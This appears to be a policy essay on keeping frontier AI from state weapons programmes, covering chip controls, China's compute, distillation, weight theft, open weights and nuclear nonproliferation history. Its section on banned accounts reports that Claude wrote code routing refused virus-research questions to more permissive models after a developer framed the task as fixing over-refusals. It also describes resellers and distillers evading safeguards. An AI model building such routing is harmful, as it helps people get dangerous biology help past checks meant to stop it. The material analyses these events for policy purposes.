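A weapons laboratory could still rent 700 H100s, enough to run many copies of an existing model. The older end-use rules forbid this if the supplier knows about it, but here too the laboratory could go through a civilian company.

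The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law.

There are early signs that the tighter restrictions are having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. Nvidia had also told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China, a fairly mild restriction that still allowed up to 49% to come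 from Chinese customers.

### Chips that report where they are

A location check built into the chip could make smuggling easier to detect. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require one in advanced AI chips for export. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

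Suppose a server in Singapore times a chip's reply to check that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply could arrive after about three milliseconds. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, and at least 25 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within ten milliseconds would therefore show that the chip is not in Shanghai.

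A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often congested. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, and the seller would learn only that it had stopped responding. That would still help investigators, who could ask the registered buyer to produce the chip instead of searching the records of shell companies. But a state with good engineers might extract the chip's secret key and use it to have another machine respond from the right place. Chips already sold may also lack the necessary features.

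Location checks would not stop a state from renting chips abroad, because those chips are where their owner says they are. The checks might also put off foreign customers. Beijing already fears hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia's products, and a feature that communicates with a server abroad would give it another reason to prefer Chinese chips. Customers should find a feature that only reports a chip's location easier to accept than one that can switch the chip off.

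### China's own chip production

Mahmood's column puts China's production of AI compute at around 4% of America's, but gives no source. The number probably comes from Epoch AI, which expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be about 3.8% of Nvidia's. McGuire's main estimate for 2026, made in December 2025, was under 3%. He reached 4% only by assuming that Huawei would make twice as many chips.

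These figures compare only two companies, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that they and Huawei together delivered 1.65 million in 2025. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 that year. But Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, so the American total is larger too. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the whole United States. China's share is probably between 1% and 4%.

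The controls on chipmaking tools and memory seem to be what keeps Huawei's output so low. Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main bottleneck. By its estimate, about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half will use a slower kind of memory instead. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

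China is also unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, according to Epoch. Until then, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which works but uses more of its limited chip supply.

### How much computing power China has in total

China has far more AI computing power than its own factories could have provided, because it also imports, smuggles and rents chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all these sources and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI services and training would need, came to almost the same total.

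The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the demand estimate in ChinaTalk depends heavily on the share of China's chips assumed to be working at any given moment. The estimate starts from a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes a share of 20%. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Both shares are within the article's range of possible values.

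By October 2026 the Institute for Progress had a higher estimate, 4.6 million, including about one million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented and about 65% of the total running on American-designed chips. The forecast predates the November rule, which could deprive China of up to about a third of that computing power if the United States enforces it well, though Chinese companies would presumably find some of it elsewhere.

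### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. To measure the gap in months, researchers usually score models on a range of tests and find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

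| Date | Gap in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 7 on average | Epoch AI's index of many tests |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | McGuire's estimate |
| September 2026 | 3 to 6 | Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, many of them Chinese |
| October 2026 | 6.5 | Institute for Progress, using Epoch's index |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch's comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 | A projection in Tom's Hardware |

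The nine months in the last row is a forecast of what may happen if American companies get better at preventing distillation. The other figures do not show a clear trend, because they compare different models in different ways. A reasonable estimate of the gap in 2026 is about six to eight months.

By contrast, Stanford University's *AI Index* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). This figure comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, but the percentage means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters mostly judge everyday answers, which are a poor guide to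 a model's ability in missile engineering.

These comparisons all use models that the public can test. American companies have kept some of their strongest models from general release, so the real gap may be larger. The gap may also be larger in some fields with military uses. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found China's Kimi K3 well behind recent American models in hacking.

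### How much delay a compute advantage buys

A simple calculation shows roughly how long a shortage of chips should hold a country back. Suppose the leader uses all its training compute to reach a new capability, and a rival has 1/*k* as much. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability by a factor *g* every year. The rival can reach it after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *k*, so

t = ln k / ln g

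Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. This means it fell by a factor *g* of about 2.8 a year. Their range of five to 14 months gives a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. Amodei guessed about 4 in January 2025. Higher values are possible, because Ho and colleagues looked at the initial stage of training and developers now gain a lot from later stages. AI may also speed up the research.

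The delay also depends on which American advantage one puts into the formula:

| American advantage (*k*) | What it compares | Years at *g* = 3 | At *g* = 6 | At *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | All AI computing power, by Parrack's estimate | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | Compute for training, by the Institute for Progress's estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 25 | Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
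| 31 | Computing power gained in 2026 with no chip exports or smuggling | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Nearly all of these delays are longer than the measured gap, partly because the formula assumes the rival's compute stays constant during the delay. If that compute instead grows by a factor *h* each year, the delay is ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *h*). With a 16-fold advantage and *g* = 3, the delay falls from 30 months to 13 if the rival's training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire gives for frontier models.

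The Institute for Progress also thinks a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, according to Heffernan. It says distillation removes about half of that lead, leaving the measured 6.5 months. If the institute got this share by subtracting 6.5 from 13, the share would also include everything else that helps Chinese companies catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a company with little compute can also copy the leaders' innovations or develop better methods of its own. The formula also assumes that American companies put all their training compute into one model, which they don't do because they compete with each other.

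The calculation also gives a rough idea of what better enforcement could achieve. Epoch estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips. If the United States had prevented all of that smuggling, the 13-month delay would be only about two months longer. Removing the 65% of China's AI computing power that runs on American-designed chips would add about five months to the delay.

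Slowing the growth of China's compute would do more. The 13-month delay would become 19 months if China's compute grew 1.9-fold a year, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's forecast of China's total, and 30 months if it didn't grow. This is a reason to prioritise the restrictions on HBM and chipmaking tools, which limit how many chips China can make each year, over chasing individual shipments.

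In all of these cases, China eventually reaches the capability. As long as training methods keep improving, chip controls can therefore delay a country from getting a model good enough to help with a particular weapon, but they cannot prevent it. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with a sixteenth of the compute can run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model until it gets more chips, although a single weapons laboratory may not need many.

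The delay could be much longer for a small state that had to train its own model. A country with one ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would face a delay of more than eight years at *g* = 3, or about five at *g* = 6. But North Korea does not have to train a model if it can download or steal one.

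## Whether the models themselves can be withheld

A weapons laboratory can benefit from a frontier model in four ways, even if its country cannot train one. It can use the model through an account, like any other customer. A developer in its country can distil the model by training another model on its answers. Spies can steal the model's weights, or a developer elsewhere can publish the weights of its own model.

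| Route | What the recipient gets | Whether the developer can stop it later | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Answers to questions | Yes, if it finds the account | Money and perhaps a middleman |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | No, once the training is done | Its own model, engineers and many chips |
| Theft | The model itself | No | Spies or hackers, and chips to run it |
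| Publication | The model itself | No | Chips to run it |

### Blocked regions and banned accounts

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it bans users it finds there. In May 2026 it traced a blocked request for help with virus research to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company does no business. Many were virologists, some with ties to military institutions. The platform hid its users' locations, and its developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

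Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partner companies that do not retain conversations. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a way to fix excessive refusals.

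Banning a reseller achieves little if its operator can return quickly. If a reseller runs for *u* days before the company finds it and takes *d* days to come back, its customers have access for roughly *u*/(*u* + *d*) of the time. A reseller that lasts 60 days and returns in five gives them access 92% of the time. To reduce that to 50%, the company would have to find the reseller within five days or delay its return to 60 days. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from users it finds suspicious, which should slow their return.

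Limits on what a model will answer seem to have worked better than limits on who may use it. Anthropic's filters kept one virus researcher on its weakest models for weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, but gave up because of its safeguards. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expecting weaker safeguards. A determined user will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful company can do little alone.

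Some military users used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of a single person. DeepSeek also forwarded requests to Claude from someone working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry.

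Governments can impose much stricter limits than companies do, but the American government's attempt in June 2026 affected almost everybody. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. At a G7 lunch in June, President Macron of France had warned that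 an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Export law traditionally deals with things that move across borders, but Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models never leave the United States. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The law is clearer about some of the answers. Just Security argues that a detailed plan for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, and that export rules can cover both. But enforcing such a rule requires someone to notice the answer among millions of others.

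### What distillation copies

A developer can distil a stronger model without access to its weights, by training its own model on a large sample of the stronger model's outputs. The most valuable output is the step-by-step reasoning that the stronger model writes before answering, because the developer's model can learn the method from it as well as the result. How much the developer's model can learn depends on its size and earlier training.

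Anthropic says its own research found that distillation improves a model on a wide range of tasks. Since general reasoning helps with nearly every task, distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. Distillation does not transfer the safeguards, because Anthropic runs its filters outside the model and the copier has no reason to train its own model to refuse the same requests.

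Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies since February 2026 and published totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
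| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The operators Anthropic links to Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has measured, although DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half as high. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model.

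The attributions rest on records that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic expresses high confidence in the attributions, but it competes with all of these companies and wants the US government to restrict them. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copiers gained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes about half of the American lead, but that figure was not measured from these campaigns.

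The trade in copied answers overlaps with the trade in accounts. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought conversations that middlemen had recorded while reselling Claude. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only American models, apparently to collect their answers. A scientist who uses a reseller to get around a regional block may therefore also be helping to train a Chinese model.

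Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, looks for patterns typical of copying and tries to ban whole organisations rather than single accounts. These defences make distillation slower and more expensive, but they cannot stop it entirely, because a company has to show customers the answers they pay for. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. Keeping a model private therefore seems the best protection, but the company then earns much less from it.

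North Korea could not do much with 151 million answers unless it had a good model of its own and many chips to train it. The country benefits from distillation mainly when a Chinese company publishes the resulting model.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are a very large file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one portable drive. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model that size could run, alter and copy it indefinitely, as users of an open-weight model can, and the developer might never learn of the theft.

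A single stolen model could help a weapons programme for as long as the work lasts, because a model good enough to help with a particular missile or pathogen stays good enough when newer models appear. It may have little commercial value after a year or two, so a thief who wanted it for commercial purposes would have to steal the next one.

It also takes only one careless company for withholding to fail. If five companies had equally capable models and each had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. These figures are illustrative, and the risks would not be fully independent, since one hacking technique might work on several companies.

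In 2024 the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of those agencies.

A company worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence needs at least level 4, and probably level 5 if its model could decide the balance of power. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its standard was meant to stop criminals and most other private attackers, but expressly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. One measure limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, such a limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At ten megabits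 a second, for example, 2.8 terabytes would take about 26 days to transfer. The limit does not prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Companies with closed models have a strong commercial reason to protect them, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) said they were investing "vast resources" in doing so. In one failed attack in spring 2026, a Russian criminal spent four days trying to steal access keys from about 30 AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026). But a key only lets someone use a model, and a criminal working for four days is a much weaker opponent than an intelligence agency that can work for years.

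Chinese officials also worry about theft. In July 2026 they were considering making stealing or leaking the country's proprietary AI technology an offence under its National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Published weights

Governments don't need to steal a model that its developer has published. Russia, Iran and North Korea can download whatever Chinese or American developers release, regardless of their relations with either country. As early as 2024, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in *Geopolitical Considerations* that "countries of concern" could use open models for military and intelligence purposes.

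A surveillance system in Mali shows how little a developer can do about local models. A consultant used Claude to design the system, which monitors about 25 million phone SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working because the service runs it on its own computers with a local AI model.

Closed models do not stay far ahead of models that anyone can download. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in mid-June 2026, and American government evaluators judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a model about six months older, according to National Law Review. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced groups make a new kind of catastrophic biological weapon. That is somewhat reassuring about GLM-5.2, although two models with similar overall scores may differ in their biology capabilities.

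In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. If open models continue to trail American ones by six to eight months, anyone could download a comparable model between December 2026 and February 2027. It might take longer, because Chinese companies cannot easily distil a model that the public cannot use. They might also stop publishing their best models.

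American export law places few limits on weights once they are public. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule exempted published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only "at the right chokepoints". The most obvious one is the moment before release, when one company still has the only copies. After release, a government can still restrict the large cloud companies that host the model and the chips that run it, though a single weapons laboratory needs few chips.

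The US government would also face constitutional questions if it tried to license the publication of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with a rigorous assessment of each model's risks determining how much its developer may release. This is sensible for weapons risks because it would leave the great majority of models unrestricted, but a developer in another country could ignore it.

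The US government has instead considered measures against Chinese models. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions over distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Sanctions might keep American businesses from using Kimi and might punish Moonshot for copying Claude, but they would not stop an Iranian engineer from downloading the Kimi model.

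Critics doubt that restricting American open models would help either. Just Security argues that restrictions probably could not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. Other countries do want open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government AI projects outside the United States and China, found that 23 of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method used existing open weights, some of them alongside models built from scratch. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. For a state weapons programme, the answer depends on whether another developer publishes a model nearly as good, and in 2026 that developer was usually Chinese.

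Anthropic has argued that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Even a complete end to publication would not prevent this, which is a good reason not to treat open release as the whole problem. But the argument concerns China's own programmes, not what North Korea or Iran could get.

### China starts to restrict its models

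Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that open releases had continued despite predictions since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 that Beijing would end them. Beijing had good reasons to allow them. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights partly make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to design for.

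By then the government was also worried. In July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as forbidding public release, according to CNAS (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to fear of the models' hacking abilities. Days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to settle on tiers, with basic models free to all, frontier models subject to a security review and the most sensitive ones kept in China.

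On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14 at all. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a large model's weights and key private technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- **Training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations.** No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
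- **At least two trillion parameters.** Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had crossed this line, including Kimi K3, but several other developers were likely to cross it with their next releases.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The draft counts public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use and other qualities, but does not say whose rankings.

The parameter test works better for Chinese models than the compute test does. Companies short of chips often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task, so training them takes fewer operations than their size suggests. But a company could avoid the parameter test by staying just under two trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid and gives officials the most discretion.

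The exemption for weights that are already public gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. One part of the rules took effect immediately, requiring anyone who exports a listed technology to register with the government first. ChinaTalk thinks officials want the registration data to help them decide what to license.

The Chinese draft uses the same 10²⁶ figure as the abandoned American rule, but it could require a licence for future publication of weights, whereas the American rule controlled closed weights and let developers publish freely. Shivam reports that ordinary access through websites and apps would stay outside the Chinese rules. A foreign weapons laboratory might therefore be unable to download new models but could still send questions to a server in China, where the Chinese company, and presumably the Chinese government, could see them.

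It is not yet clear how strict the rules will be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the promise of quick clearance for open-source releases would mean in practice. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but has not yet done so, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal on 17 November.

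Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

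Leaving material on hacking out of a model's training is a stronger safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because a user cannot unlock something the model never learned. Xiaojian Li, the founder of a Chinese AI safety firm, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. A state with its own hackers could restore some of the ability by training the model on their work, and a state with records from an old weapons programme could likewise train it on those records. The reductions concern hacking, not missile software or biology, although Tencent's chief AI scientist expects models to become dangerous in biology soon.

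### Whether Washington and Beijing share an interest

Both governments have now tried to keep advanced AI from foreigners, and both fear hackers who use it. These might be reason enough for each to withhold its strongest models from third countries, even without a treaty. But a government that withholds its models alone gains very little, because one published model is enough to supply everyone.

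Suppose that the only country to publish the best open models gains *m* in sales and influence, and that two publishers share it equally. Suppose also that each government suffers harm *h* once such a model is available to everyone. Each government then faces these results:

| | The other publishes | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes | *m*/2 − *h* | *m* − *h* |
| It withholds | −*h* | 0 |

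If the other government lets its companies publish, withholding gains a government nothing and loses it *m*/2. If the other withholds, withholding too is better only when *h* is greater than *m*. Both can reliably hold back if each fears the models more than it values the market and trusts the other to hold back. If *h* is between *m*/2 and *m*, both would be better off if both withheld, but each would still be tempted to publish.

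For hacking tools, *h* is probably large for both countries, since each has banks, power grids and government networks to protect. It is probably large for biological weapons too, because a disease released by another state could reach either country. China's proposed export ban fits this reasoning, since it covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets.

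The two countries' interests differ much more over conventional weapons. China has less to fear than the United States from Russian drones or better Iranian missiles, so its *h* is small, and it may gain influence by supplying the models. The American government is in a similar position with the Gulf states, whose armed forces it would rather see stronger than Iran's. Neither government is likely to withhold a model from a partner just because the model would improve the partner's weapons.

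Beijing also has motives unrelated to proliferation. ChinaTalk describes the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, although Xi regards such protection as part of national security. A licence system designed to protect intellectual property would let Beijing deny a model to an American competitor and approve it for a Russian missile design bureau.

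## What nuclear nonproliferation achieved and why

For more than seventy years, governments have had to decide whether to share nuclear technology with partners who might use it for weapons. Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said that by the 1970s an American president might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Nine have them now. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which together had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. South Africa secretly built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

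Kennedy was warning about what could happen if governments failed to act, so his figure does not reliably measure what their policies prevented. Lack of ability does not explain why more countries have not built nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make them. About thirty countries have looked into building them at some time, and ten have done so. Scholars disagree about what stopped the rest.

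### The treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested a device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

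The bargain is unequal, but members also benefit from each other's promises. Argentina has less reason to build a bomb if it is confident that Brazil isn't building one. A government may be willing to forgo nuclear weapons, or to refrain from publishing AI models, only if it trusts others to do the same. The treaty provides for inspections to create that trust.

The IAEA carries out the inspections under safeguards agreements. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 1,020 left. If the inspectors find only 1,010, they must work out whether somebody took the missing 10 kilograms or the measurements were slightly wrong. In a plant that handles many tonnes, measurement errors alone can exceed the amount a bomb needs, so inspectors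 also seal containers and install cameras.

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. Iraq ran its secret programme partly at a site they visited regularly. After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access. Allison and Herzog note that it applies only in countries that consent to it. The IAEA did not approve the text until 1997, six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

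### Pressure from outside the treaty

Supplier governments also restrict what they sell. In 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test, seven of them began meeting in London to agree on common rules. Now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has grown to 48 members, which keep shared lists of goods that need an export licence. Since 1992, members have generally required any country other than the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can receive reactors or nuclear fuel. The rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group exempted India from this requirement.

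The United States has also reduced other countries' desire for nuclear weapons by promising to defend them. South Korea, then authoritarian, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington withdrew some of its troops. American officials pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium, and warned the South Korean government that the alliance was at risk. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plant the following year. The United States combined a supply restriction, a threat and a security guarantee, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

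Sanctions may work best as a threat. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that went ahead anyway had little trade or aid to lose. This would explain the poor reputation of sanctions, since people notice only the cases in which the threat failed.

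Sabotage and bombing have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a determined secret one. Inspectors uncovered the secret programme in 1991.

### Soviet help to China

In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Mao Zedong's political support, and expected China to remain a junior ally under Soviet protection. Soviet specialists trained Chinese scientists and helped design and equip a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

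The two governments soon fell out. Moscow announced in June 1959 that it would not supply the sample bomb, and it withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960. But the Chinese kept the plant and the training. They finished the work themselves, and in October 1964 they tested a bomb made with uranium from Lanzhou. In 1969 the two countries fought on their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union had helped China build the bomb because it assumed that the two countries would remain allies for as long as China had the technology.

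### A research reactor in India

The United States launched its Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. American officials wanted to win friends in the Cold War, open markets for American companies and establish the principle of international inspection.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier insisted on inspections, which barely existed at the time. The Americans also trained Indian scientists, and India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

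India used that plutonium in its nuclear test of May 1974. It claimed to have kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion." Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the supplier governments tightened their rules, but the reactor kept running until 2010. India did not test again until 1998. Supplying the reactor was probably a smaller mistake than accepting a vague promise that let India decide what counted as peaceful.

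### Khan's customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he used the same middlemen and workshops to supply other countries, and made money from the sales. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval, but many analysts doubt this. North Korea may have paid partly in missile technology.

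Khan's three customers got very different results. Iran received designs and parts from 1987 and based its standard centrifuge on his design, but it did not enrich uranium on any real scale until 2006. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and in 2010 showed an American visitor a plant with some 2,000. Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, ordered another 10,000 of a better type and obtained documents on weapon design. It never had a working enrichment plant, and many of the parts were still in their crates when inspectors arrived.

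Libya's order also exposed the network. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and two months later Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korea's government has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

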